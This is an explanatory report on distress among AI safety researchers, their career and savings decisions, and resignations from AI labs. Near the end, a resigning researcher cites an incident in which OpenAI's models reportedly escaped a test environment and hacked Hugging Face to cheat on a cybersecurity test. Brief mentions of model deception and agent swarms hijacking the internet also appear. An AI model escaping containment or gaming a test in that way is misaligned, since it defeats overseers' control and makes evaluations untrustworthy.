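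Researchers could learn more by following the same people over time. *Viral Transmission?* (Bendau, Petzold and colleagues, 2024) tracked media use and mental strain in this way over the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic. A study of AI researchers could recruit both worried and unworried people, record what they read about AI, and ask them every few days about their mood, sleep and P(doom).

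Serious AI incidents would provide natural tests, because people who read many posts and people who read few would both learn the main facts within days. If discussion mostly passes on information, both groups should become more worried by a similar amount, and posts that repeat the news should have little further effect. If discussion amplifies alarm, heavy readers should become more frightened with each repetition.

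But anxious people may choose to read more, so the study would also need an experiment. Half the volunteers could stay off X and the forums for a month and receive a short daily summary of the same facts. If they ended up as well informed as the others but calmer, the discussion was probably adding fear. With about 175 people in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small difference in mood (0.3 standard deviations). With 40 in each, or about as many people as answered Greenberg's survey in total, the difference would have to be twice as large to give the same chance.

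Volunteers who left the forums might also miss the people who had kept them calm. A third group could therefore give up public feeds but keep private chats with colleagues.

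## Insecure jobs and competition as a rival explanation

When a post on the Effective Altruism Forum presented Greenberg's survey as evidence about AI safety workers, one commenter thought the results resembled early-career academia, where people also compete for status, work long hours and find it hard to switch off. The commenter, who does not work in AI safety, accepted that fear of catastrophe probably explained some of the distress, but suspected that people in the field were too ready to attribute their stress to the exceptional importance of their work because that explanation is flattering.

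The cause of researchers' anxiety affects what would help. Longer contracts and better management could relieve stress caused by working conditions, but someone afraid of human extinction would still be afraid in a permanent job.

### The comparison with academia

The commenter got the academic figures from a chatbot. Three of them come closest to Greenberg's questions.

| Problem | Greenberg's respondents | Early-career academics | Who the academics were |
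|---|---|---|---|
| Imposter feelings | 60% | 42% "frequent" | 302 PhD students in Australia |
| Considered leaving | 45%, including those who considered cutting back | 51% | About 7,600 postdocs surveyed by the journal *Nature* |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24% to 26.5% | PhD students (24%) and *Nature*'s postdocs (26.5%) |

The studies are real, but they measured imposter feelings differently from Greenberg. His respondents ticked "imposter syndrome" on a list, whereas academic studies often use the Clance Impostor Phenomenon Scale, in which people rate 20 statements from 1 to 5. *The impostor phenomenon among doctoral students* classes a total of 61 to 80 as frequent imposter feelings and anything higher as intense. The commenter also reported that more than 26% of the Australian students had intense imposter thoughts. If that study used the same bands, these students were in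 addition to the 42%, making the academic total about 68%, higher than Greenberg's 60%. The review also cites 51% for PhD students at Ghent University and 56% for psychology graduate students in Romania.

Greenberg's figure for leaving is the lower of the two, even though it includes people who only considered cutting back. If both groups were equally distressed, it should be higher. However, leaving science and leaving a particular cause are different decisions.

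The 24% for depression comes from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation* (Satinsky, Kimura and colleagues, 2021), which combined studies of PhD students. That figure counts only clinically significant symptoms, whereas Greenberg's 29% also includes milder ones. *Prevalence and severity of mental health problems in early-career researchers* (Dreisoerner, Goetz and colleagues, 2026), a later and much larger analysis, combined data on 138,446 people, nearly all of them doctoral students. About 30% scored above the cut-off for depressive symptoms, and about 30% scored above the cut-off for anxiety. The rates among young adults in general were 8–17% for depressive symptoms and 6–10% for anxiety, so a field with the same rates as academia would still have unusually high levels of distress.

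Academic results also vary widely. In *Exploring relationships between self-compassion, impostor phenomenon, and mental health among doctoral students*, 57% of about 1,225 students scored above the cut-off for moderate to severe depression. AI safety could look calm or troubled depending on which academic study it is compared with. Part of the variation comes from sampling. Average symptom severity was about 36 out of 100 in studies that Dreisoerner and colleagues classed as using convenience samples (whoever is easy to recruit). It was about 18 points lower in studies that sampled randomly or surveyed everyone. The convenience samples are the fairer comparison for Greenberg's volunteers.

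Anxiety is the measure most likely to show a real difference. In Greenberg's survey, 54% chose anxiety or worry, while the commenter's list gives figures of 17% and 39% for academics. But the academic figures again count only symptoms of a disorder.

Greenberg's remark that very few of his respondents seemed to have a disorder suggests the opposite. If his team used cut-offs like those in the academic studies, the people working on catastrophic risks and other urgent causes were in much better mental health than doctoral students. This would be the fairest comparison, but his team may have found few cases because it used a stricter definition.

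### Whether AI safety jobs are more secure

Another commenter argued that similar rates of distress in AI safety and academia point to a special burden in AI safety. *Doctoral researchers' mental health and PhD training satisfaction* lists unstable finances and fierce competition for jobs among the main sources of stress in academia. The commenter said AI safety is comparatively well funded and lacks those problems. Suppose insecure work adds 15 percentage points to the rate of distress in academia. If AI safety reached the same rate without insecure work, something else would have to add those 15 points, and fear of catastrophe is an obvious candidate.

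The argument fails if AI safety jobs are insecure too. A detailed reply in the same discussion said that many people in the field live on short fellowships and grants, much as postdocs live on short contracts. Its figures mostly match their sources, but some support its claim less well than others.

Getting into AI safety research is hard. MATS is a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. It received 2,203 applications for summer 2026 and made 126 offers, or 5.7%, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* Pivotal, a nine-week fellowship, usually accepts around 3% of applicants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of hiring in the field, found that many fellowships accept less than 3%.

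*AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* includes an account by someone who spent six months "floundering" and unsuccessfully applying to fellowships. A reply described the usual route as an introductory course, applications to the competitive paid fellowships, then unpaid programmes, then the paid fellowships again.

Acceptance rates can explain distress among applicants, such as the recent graduate Ezra in Ivanov's examples. They explain less about Greenberg's respondents, who already worked in their fields. For people in that position, how long their funding lasts matters more.

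The first phase of MATS lasts 10 or 12 weeks. According to MATS (2026), about 75% of fellows then continue for another 6 to 12 months. An advertisement for the autumn programme lists a stipend of $7,680 a month during the extension. That is about $92,000 a year, well above what most postdocs earn, so the second commenter was right about pay. But even a fellow with the longest extension has to find another position within about 15 months of starting. OpenAI (2026) offers a safety fellowship that lasts less than five months. MATS has since announced a MATS Residency of 6 to 24 months, which is closer to a postdoc.

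The rejoinder's employment figures come from a follow-up of people who completed the MATS extension in 2024. Of 36 participants, 18 responded about five months after it ended. Six were doing independent research, four were doing PhDs and three were unemployed. The report gives the share working at established safety organisations as 6% in one place and about 17% in another, and the rejoinder used the higher figure. Three out of 18 is an unemployment rate of 17%, but even if the respondents were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 39%.

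Larger surveys give a better picture of alumni's prospects. In a 2024 survey of 72 MATS alumni, 49% had jobs or internships in AI safety and 29% were doing independent research. Most of the 123 people who answered a 2025 survey of MATS alumni worked at AI safety organisations, although successful alumni were more likely to reply, according to the analysis. MATS also reports that about 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security. This shows that people stay in the field, but the figure includes both people moving from one six-month grant to the next and people with permanent jobs.

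The evidence that people go from one fellowship to another is weaker than it looks. Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* examined the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships and found that 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship, but only 11.1% had done one afterwards (6.9% among MATS fellows). Some may have wanted a second fellowship for the experience, as students do several internships. On the other hand, the sample included people still in their first fellowship, who had not yet had a chance to do another, and it covered only a third to a half of all alumni, by Clay's estimate.

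The projection of 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places in 2026 comes from people who run training programmes. They published it in April while advertising a new programme for non-researchers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* repeats the number without independently counting the places.

These places are spread over a year. If 2,250 people each held one for three months, about 560 would be fellows at any given time; at six months each, about 1,125 would be. The rejoinder cites an estimate of 1,100 full-time staff at organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety, though this may miss a few thousand people elsewhere. If there are 1,100 to 3,000 other workers, fellows would make up between about a sixth and a half of the field. Nobody has published a recent headcount to narrow this range.

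AI safety therefore does share academia's insecurity, at least for people starting out, even if the field has plenty of money. But employers are short of experienced researchers who can work independently and supervise others, so these researchers can probably find another job fairly easily.

### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations predict different results for people whose job security and beliefs about AI don't go together.

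| Situation | If fear of catastrophe is the main cause | If insecure work is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent job, high P(doom) | Distressed | Mostly well |
| Three-month contract, low P(doom) | Mostly well | Distressed |
| A worried fellow gets a permanent job | Little improvement | Clear improvement |
| A serious AI incident occurs | Distress rises | Little change, unless jobs are affected |

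A survey would need to ask about both P(doom) and contract length, because they may be linked. Someone who expects human-level AI within three years might choose a short fellowship over a five-year PhD. Comparing fellows with permanent staff would then mix up the effect of the contract with the effect of the belief. The survey should also record working hours, which are a separate cause of exhaustion.

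Job insecurity and fear of AI catastrophe may also reinforce each other. An AI safety researcher who loses a fellowship loses income and perhaps a career, as any postdoc would, but may also feel shut out of the effort to prevent extinction. If so, distress would be worst among people with both a high P(doom) and a short contract, and a more secure job would help even though insecurity was only part of the problem.

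### Evidence for each explanation

Trainees seem to think a lot about jobs. Sixteen people answered a survey towards the end of the 2024 MATS extension, and most worried about how few AI safety jobs there were or whether they were qualified for them. Between 30% and 50% mentioned funding and stability. Doubts about whether AI can be made safe at all were less common. However, the survey was about career plans, so respondents had little reason to mention fear of dying.

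Studies of academics show that many of the problems Greenberg found can occur without any threat of extinction. In *Personal, social and relational predictors of UK postgraduate researcher mental health problems*, doctoral researchers with more imposter thoughts, more loneliness and longer working weeks had more symptoms of depression and anxiety. The study does not show which came first. Greenberg also lists fear of death, which has no counterpart in the commenter's comparison with academia and is harder to blame on a short contract.

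The academic evidence that job insecurity causes distress is weak. Dreisoerner and colleagues blame short contracts and the shortage of permanent posts, largely because individual characteristics such as gender and career stage explained little of the distress. But they did not compare people on short contracts with people on long ones. They did separate countries where research careers depend on grants, such as the United States and Britain, from countries with more structured contracts, such as France and the Netherlands. This grouping did not significantly predict distress, and American samples were slightly less distressed than the rest. That is only weak evidence against insecurity as the main cause, because working conditions vary so much within each country.

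Fear of catastrophe is no better supported by the one rough test available. Moss compared effective altruists who favour long-term causes with those who favour nearer-term ones, and the two groups reported similar effects on their mental health, though many of these people had never worked on AI.

Distress among staff with relatively secure jobs is the best evidence that insecure contracts are not the whole explanation. Staff at AISI and the frontier labs have better job prospects than a fellow looking for the next grant, yet there is distress in both places. But work could still be the cause, since deadlines and long hours could explain much of that distress.

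Greenberg's team may already have data that would help test this explanation by comparing AI safety respondents with people working on animal welfare. The animal welfare group also often depends on grants and small nonprofits, but doesn't spend its days thinking about AI killing everyone. If insecure work were the main cause, the two groups should be similarly distressed. However, the sample is small. With 40 people in each group and a problem that affects about half of them, the rates would have to differ by roughly 22 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

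## How fear of AI shapes careers and life plans

Some people have changed careers, left university or stopped saving for retirement because of what they expect AI to do. Nobody seems to have counted them, so most of the evidence is individual stories, some second-hand. The stories also mix fear with other motives. Someone who expects powerful AI within five years may join the field because she is frightened, because it pays well, or because she wants to be there when it happens. One way to separate fear from the other motives is to ask whether she would make the same choice if she expected AI to arrive just as soon but turn out well.

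### Entering the field

80,000 Hours has been steering people towards work on AI risk for about a decade. Its co-founder Ben Todd said in *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that about 24 people came to the founders' first career talk, at Oxford, and about six of them eventually changed the direction of their lives.

The organisation advises people to look for problems that are big, neglected and potentially solvable. It has ranked AI risk first by that standard since 2016, when few people worked on it. The argument is about where one more person can do the most good, and someone could act on it without feeling afraid.

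The organisation 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus in 2025 to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it said that AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade and that there was limited time to influence it before laws and norms settled. It kept its older material online but largely stopped publishing articles on unrelated subjects. It called the change a bet that might not pay off, accepted that other causes would get less attention, and said that not everyone should work on AI. Even so, students who go there for general career advice are now more likely to come away thinking about AI.

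A few students have left university before finishing their degrees. Alice Blair, who enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2023, feared that AI would kill her before she could graduate. Forbes first reported her story, and Landymore retold it in *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* (2025). Blair now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. She had also hoped to meet people at MIT who wanted to make AI safe and was apparently disappointed, so fear may not have been her only reason for leaving.

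Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate, made a different argument to Forbes: if AI is about to automate a career, every year at college is a year lost from it. Two more years of study would use up 40% of a career with only five years left, compared with 5% of a 40-year career. This reasoning depends on expecting automation soon, not on fearing it, and works equally well for someone who thinks automation will make everybody rich. It also depends heavily on the forecast being right. A student who leaves in 2025 and is still looking for work in 2040 may regret having no degree, so a leave of absence is safer where the university allows one.

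These two cases don't show how many students think this way. Landymore notes that many others were dropping out to join AI startups, probably more for the opportunity than out of fear.

### Whether to work at a frontier lab

People who enter the field because they fear AI face an awkward choice of employer, since the companies that do much of the safety research also build the models. 80,000 Hours gives "it's complicated" as its recommendation in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024).

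The main argument for joining an AI lab is that safety researchers there can use stronger models and more computing power, and can help put their ideas into practice. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Todd, pointed out that a troubling behaviour such as deception can appear suddenly in a new generation of models, so outsiders may discover it late. He thought early access mattered less for interpretability, the study of how models work internally, because researchers still have much to learn from models that anyone can download.

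A lab can also influence its competitors. After Anthropic published a policy in 2023 on when to add safeguards to more capable models, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar ones. Todd reasoned that a few concerned employees might achieve a lot even at a careless company, because the first few can make the easiest improvements and raise the alarm if something gets out of control.

The main argument against joining a frontier lab is that most jobs there speed up AI development, leaving less time to make it safe. Even safety work can do this. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made models easier to control but also more useful, which attracted investment. 80,000 Hours guesses that much of this kind of research still reduces risk overall, but acknowledges that people disagree about which research does.

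Its rule of thumb is to avoid jobs that mainly speed up progress towards AI that could transform the world. One possible objection is that a slowdown now could make later progress faster and more dangerous, because the world would keep making chips in the meantime.

Some applicants reason that turning down a job would prevent little harm because someone else would do it. 80,000 Hours finds this unconvincing, partly because a company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best. The applicants' reasoning also implies that someone else in a safety role would do nearly as much good as they would.

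Todd thinks much of the disagreement about working at AI labs comes from different estimates of P(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe. People who consider catastrophe very likely and safety research hopeless tend to want an indefinite pause, and they see working at a lab as useless or harmful. People who think AI is coming anyway and that humanity will probably survive are more eager to join a lab and try to improve the odds.

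People with similar fears can choose differently. Evan Hubinger works at Anthropic despite having a P(doom) above 10%. Jacob Coxon moved there from OpenAI in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, then left the industry within months, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic Researcher Quits Over ‘Out-of-Control’ AI Fears* (Ramkumar, 2026). Coxon found Anthropic's safety efforts earnest but concluded that no company could develop AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. So the choice depends not only on P(doom) but also on how much good people think one company can do while the others keep racing.

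Pay and prestige make it harder to think clearly about whether to work at an AI lab. Todd said that people who conclude that the most useful job is at a famous, fast-growing company with high salaries should question their motives, because that conclusion is very convenient. Employees may also come to share their colleagues' views without hearing a good argument for them. Todd suggested that employees write down in advance what would make them reconsider, and find friends who will tell them when their standards are slipping. Such checks can be tiring, though. 80,000 Hours lists stress as a drawback of lab jobs, especially the stress of repeatedly judging whether one's own work is harmful.

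The arguments for and against working at an AI lab are both stronger now than in 2024. The labs keep more powerful models to themselves, so outsiders miss more. But the labs are also closer to automating AI research, so helping them move faster is more dangerous.

### Staying, cutting back or leaving

In Greenberg's survey, 45% of respondents had at least considered cutting back or leaving, but nobody seems to have followed up on what such people did. Todd's impression is that people who disagree with their company's mission tend to last only a couple of years. He said nearly everyone at OpenAI who was especially concerned about safety had left, some of them publicly. Many people who leave a lab keep working on AI safety elsewhere.

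High pay can lead lab employees to put off leaving. They often receive more if they stay for the first few years, and some find that these "golden handcuffs" keep them there longer than they think is right. So an employee who stays may be as frightened as one who leaves.

People who leave AI research can feel better even if they still fear AI. In *No-one in my org puts money in their pension*, Tobes (2024) recalls meeting a machine learning PhD student in London in 2021 who thought AI was going to kill him. Nobody in his lab took the idea seriously, which made him feel lonely and "a bit crazy". A year later he had quit the PhD and felt much better, but still thought AI would probably kill him. If the account is accurate, his belief can't have been the only cause of his distress. Leaving the lab may have helped, but so may the end of Britain's lockdowns. Tobes had suspected at the time that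 lockdown loneliness was part of the problem.

Alarm gives other people energy. Tobes also describes an alignment researcher who was "not super hopeful" about his own ideas but talked about them with excitement. Tobes had felt hopeless on many mornings in early 2023, when funding for the project Tobes relied on for a living was also uncertain. That June, Tobes was proud of organising an AI governance event for about 70 people, but felt afraid again on seeing how many of them expected catastrophe.

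A reader of the essay wrote that the possibility of doom can free people to concentrate on what matters, and that love of life is a better motive for this work than fear of death. These few accounts come from people who chose to share them. They show that alarm and a sense of purpose can go together, but not which is more common.

Short timelines can also discourage people from cutting back. Labenz said some people now think they may have only one more phase of their career, so they feel it is time to commit everything to it.

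### Retirement savings

At a London party in 2022, the cheerful alignment researcher told Tobes that nobody at his workplace paid more than the minimum into a pension, despite the government's incentives, because they doubted they would need it. The essay's title overstates this story. British employers must enrol most of their staff in a pension, and the minimum contribution is usually 8% of a band of earnings, including the employer's share. The story is also second-hand, and Tobes wrote it down from memory more than a year later.

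Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, said in 2025 that he wasn't saving for retirement because he didn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said he expected everything to be automated by the time he could use retirement savings, if people were still alive.

In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, two readers said they still paid into a pension. A third joked that people who work on catastrophic risks could treat their pension as a performance bonus. After Google and OpenAI announced new models in February 2024, a fourth regretted every contribution they had made. This reader's median date for powerful AI had moved less than the late end of their range, and a late arrival now seemed less likely to them. The late end matters most for someone decades from retirement, because a pension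 is most useful if the world stays fairly normal until then.

A simple model shows how much such beliefs should change saving. Suppose a woman has an amount of money W to divide between her working life and old age. She saves s, and believes there is a probability q that her savings will matter. If her satisfaction rises with the logarithm of what she spends, and she cares as much about old age as about the present, she should choose s to maximise

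ln(W − s) + q × ln(s)

An extra pound saved costs her 1/(W − s) in satisfaction now and adds an expected q/s later. She should save until the two are equal, which gives

s/W = q/(1 + q)

A rougher rule comes from *How much money should we be saving for retirement*, a draft post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It recommends multiplying normal savings by the chance that AI will not have transformed the world by retirement. If that chance is the same as q, the two methods give these results:

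| Chance that savings will matter (q) | Share saved in the model | Share saved under the rougher rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 5% |

Someone with a 90% P(doom) should therefore still save something. According to the post, the right amount may be somewhat higher than its rule gives, as it is in the model. A commenter in *Rational retirement plans* similarly argued, without the algebra, that short timelines may justify saving less but probably not saving nothing.

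The probability that retirement savings will turn out to be useless, q, includes both P(doom) and the chance that AI makes everyone too rich to need them. A person who sees a 30% chance of extinction before retirement and a 20% chance of universal abundance has a q of 0.5. Elon Musk predicted that abundance alone would make retirement saving pointless within a decade or two, which Schrager (2026) disputes in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*. A person who stops saving may therefore be optimistic about AI rather than afraid of it.

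The 50% figure is unrealistically high because the model gives old age as much weight as the whole of working life. If that weight is lowered so that she saves 15% when q is 1, she saves about 8% when q is 0.5 and just under 2% when q is 0.1. By this measure, the researchers who paid only the British minimum were acting roughly as if their savings had an even chance of mattering, which is a much less extreme belief than the essay's title suggests.

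In the model, she should always save something, but only because she is assumed to have no other income in old age. Under logarithmic utility, having nothing to spend is infinitely bad, so even a tiny chance of growing old justifies some saving. If a state pension will instead give her 20% of W, the share she should save in the original model, with equal weights, becomes (q − 0.2)/(1 + q). This is 20% when q is 0.5, and zero when q is 0.2 or less. A very high P(doom) could therefore justify making no voluntary contributions if the state pension is enough to live on.

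An impatient person would save less, and someone more afraid of poverty would save more. For example, someone with a relative risk aversion of 2, instead of the 1 that logarithmic utility implies, would save 24% when q is 0.1 and savings earn no return. The model also assumes a single decision, whereas real savers can adjust as they learn more.

The model also leaves out the possibility that AI makes savings more valuable. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) describes an economy in which AI does the work and people with more capital benefit most. Households that expect this may save heavily to secure a larger share of the benefits. According to *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI*, a summary of the paper, this competition could push interest rates to 10–16% without leaving anyone relatively better off. A worker who expects to lose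 her job to AI soon has a simpler reason to save, because she may need the money long before she retires.

People who do save for retirement can often withdraw the money early. Jeff Kaufman (2024), in *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines*, argues that Americans who avoid retirement accounts to stay flexible are often making a mistake. With a Roth 401(k), a workplace account funded from taxed pay, savers pay no tax on growth and have some protection from bankruptcy and lawsuits. They can also withdraw money early in several ways, though some require the employer's permission or leaving the job. British pensions are less flexible, which matters to someone who might want to live on savings while doing unpaid safety research. Most people can't use the money before age 55, rising to 57 in 2028.

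### Marriage and children

Some people make long commitments despite their fear of AI. Ajeya Cotra, a 31-year-old who studies the risk of AI taking over the world, sees a one in six chance that she will die because of AI before turning 40. In *Til death or the Singularity*, she estimates that a marriage beginning today will last about ten years on average.

Cotra expects marriages to be shorter mostly because of scenarios in which people survive. In those scenarios, Cotra expects superhuman AI to offer couples choices that marriage was never designed for, such as stopping ageing or copying their minds onto computers, and thinks they should then decide again whether to stay together. Cotra thinks a short marriage could still be very meaningful, and the essay compares it to a wedding before a war.

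There is even less evidence about whether fear of AI affects decisions to have children. A few forum users have said they feel torn about it, but nobody seems to have measured whether a high P(doom) leads AI researchers to have fewer children. Long hours and expensive housing in San Francisco or London could have the same effect.

The savings model is little help in deciding whether to have children, because the child would bear much of the risk and childhood has value even if it doesn't lead to old age. As a rough historical comparison, about 15% of babies in England and Wales in 1900 died before their first birthday, a higher risk than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. Few people today think those babies' parents were wrong to have them, but parents then had much less choice, so the comparison doesn't prove that the risk is acceptable. Putting off children is also harder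 to make up for than putting off a pension, because a woman who waits from 33 to 43 may lose the chance to have them.

### Putting off rest until the danger has passed

People who expect a few decisive years for AI may put off rest until those years are over, but they don't know when that will be. Until January 2026, 80,000 Hours' explanation of its new strategy described AGI by 2030 as plausible. It now refers to AGI within the next decade, and considers it more likely between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. Someone who had put off long holidays until 2030 might now have to wait another five years.

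Todd argued that people should plan around the years when their work can make the most difference, which may not be the years just before AGI. If change is slow, there could be important work to do 10 or 15 years after AGI. He recommended planning over at least five to ten years. In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, MacAskill and Taylor (2026) similarly question whether people should concentrate on the scenarios in which powerful AI arrives soonest.

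Even a short horizon leaves time for some training. Todd gave the example of someone who spends a year becoming 20% more productive, which he thought would make up for the lost year in roughly four or five years. It would actually take five years of work after the training, so a five-year plan that included the training year would fall slightly short. If the training made her 50% more productive, it would take two years.

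The same calculation applies to rest. A three-month break takes up 5% of a five-year plan. The break makes up for the lost time if it helps her get slightly over 5% more done in the remaining time, or if it prevents a burnout that would have kept her off work for more than three months.

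## Researchers who resigned and gave safety as the reason

Most people who leave AI companies give no public reason. A few have said they left because they thought AI was dangerous or that their employer was handling the danger badly. Their complaints vary widely, and one was about advertising, but press reports often group these departures together as warnings about extinction.

### Departures from 2023 to early 2026

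Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, at 75. He told the New York Times that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away. He didn't want companies to build larger systems until they knew whether they could control them. He left so that he could talk about the dangers without considering how this would affect Google, which he said had "acted very responsibly". He also said he was getting too old for detailed technical work, so he might have retired soon anyway.

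Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led a team studying how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. Both left in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for some time, and that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His most concrete complaint was about computing power. OpenAI had promised his team 20% of its computing resources for their research, but the team struggled to get what it needed, according to TIME. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thanked Leike and said the company was committed to doing more. That August, Altman promised at least 20% for safety work across the whole company. This was a looser commitment because many more kinds of work could count towards it. Leike's objection was to OpenAI rather than the whole industry, since he soon moved to Anthropic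 to help lead similar research.

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also lists Sutskever's departure as motivated by safety. Sutskever did not give that reason himself, and wrote in his farewell message that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, had left a month earlier because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. He later told the New York Times that his P(doom) was 70%. He also said that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India before a safety board it shared with OpenAI had approved the test. Some OpenAI staff believed this version used the unreleased model GPT-4. Microsoft first denied the story and then confirmed it.

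Steven Adler left OpenAI in November 2024 after four years of safety work there, and announced his departure in January 2025. He wrote that he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development. When he thought about where to raise a family or how much to save for retirement, he wondered whether humanity would last that long. He called the race between labs a very risky gamble and said no lab knew how to make AGI safe. His post did not quite give this fear as his reason for leaving, though news reports understandably read it that way.

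Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February 2026. In a letter to colleagues that he also posted on X, he wrote that the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and "a whole series of interconnected crises". He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was, for himself and for the organisation, to let values govern actions. He hoped to study poetry after leaving. According to NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026), many readers guessed that Anthropic had compromised on safety, but Sharma did not name any decision he disagreed with.

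Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI, resigned the same week because the company had begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In a New York Times essay, she wrote that people had told the chatbot about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, and that advertising based on those conversations could manipulate people in ways nobody yet knew how to detect or prevent. She did not think advertising was wrong in itself and accepted that OpenAI needed money. She expected the company's first advertisements to follow its own rules, but thought the need for revenue would gradually weaken those rules.

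### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon's departure in September 2026 attracted by far the most attention. Coxon, a 27-year-old from Britain who studied mathematics at Cambridge, had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which an AI model learns from vast quantities of data. He worked at OpenAI from July 2023, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026), and moved to Anthropic in 2026. Most of those who had left frontier labs with public warnings were safety researchers, but Coxon had helped build the capabilities he now feared. He said he was leaving the industry altogether.

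News reports give different dates for Coxon's announcement. Nolan gave Monday, most others gave Tuesday, and copies of the post in some newspapers are dated Wednesday 9 September. Tuesday is correct, because X encodes the time of posting in each post's ID number, and Coxon's decodes to 12:04 a.m. Universal Time on 9 September, which was just after 5 p.m. on Tuesday 8 September in San Francisco.

Queally (2026) reproduces the announcement and the six points that followed it. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that exceeds human intelligence.

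Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said people at Anthropic understood the stakes well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that a private company should not be taking on everyone's behalf.

Coxon's most quoted claim was that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". This is a claim about other people's beliefs, and "could" doesn't give a probability. Researchers who put the chance at 1% and at 50% might both say that AI could do this. Coxon added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives and senior researchers who sounded measured in the press had told him privately that they were afraid.

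He was more hopeful about cooperation, because he thought recent incidents had made it easier for American labs to agree to slow down together. But he thought preventing a global race might require something as drastic as a temporary ban on making models more capable. He ended by asking researchers at the labs whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway", or use the moment to demand different conditions.

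In an interview with TIME, reprinted by The Bhutanese as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he gave two reasons for leaving: "things are speeding up" and "they're not under control". No single discovery prompted the decision. He cited AI's recent solutions to old mathematical problems as evidence of speed, and feared that similar progress in AI research would let each generation of models speed up work on the next. As evidence of poor control, he cited an incident that summer in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

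Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that it would later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped staff to justify pressing on. His complaint was therefore about Anthropic's decision to take part in the race, and he did not accuse it of breaking its own rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon never called either company's safety work fake, only inadequate to the pressure it was under.

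On 13 September Coxon appeared on Laura Kuenssberg's Sunday programme on the BBC. According to The News International, he said that without a slowdown soon there was "a strong chance" of AI ending humanity in the near term. His original post had given no odds. He thought AI could end humanity within about two years. He also said that swarms of AI agents might hijack parts of the internet in six months to a year, a danger that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just described in an essay. Coxon said a slowdown would have to include China, or it would only give the lead to whoever carried on.

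He told the BBC that some of his former colleagues were quietly making backup plans and had thought about buying property in the countryside in case society became unstable. Most of them still believed AI could do great good, for instance in disease research, but feared what might happen first. If he is right, fear of AI is affecting where some lab employees think of living as well as how they save. But this is a second-hand account of private conversations, and people who think about buying a house in the country may never do it.

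Coxon gave up unvested equity, although some coverage implied that he handed back shares he already owned. Anthropic's employees have to stay six months before any of their shares vest, he told Mills, and he left after four. TechSpot dates his move to July, which would mean he stayed only about two months, but either way he left before reaching six. According to Nolan, Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so working two more months might have been worth a great deal to him. He still owns equity in OpenAI.

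### Colleagues who agreed but stayed

Evan Hubinger backed Coxon on X less than an hour and a half after the first post, in the reply that put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". He said the risk from present models was low, but he worried about superintelligence produced by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

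His agreement does not confirm Coxon's deadline, because "within the next decade" runs to 2036 and "the end of the decade" is about 2030. Someone could put the chance of extinction above 10% by 2036 and still think most of the danger comes after 2030.

Later that evening, Samuel Marks posted a thread saying that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly in the next few years, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported. According to Nolan, Marks said companies keep building it because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align AI, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". The Washington Times (2026) quoted him as saying that many staff at AI developers "desperately want to slow down". Joe Benton, another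 safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg.

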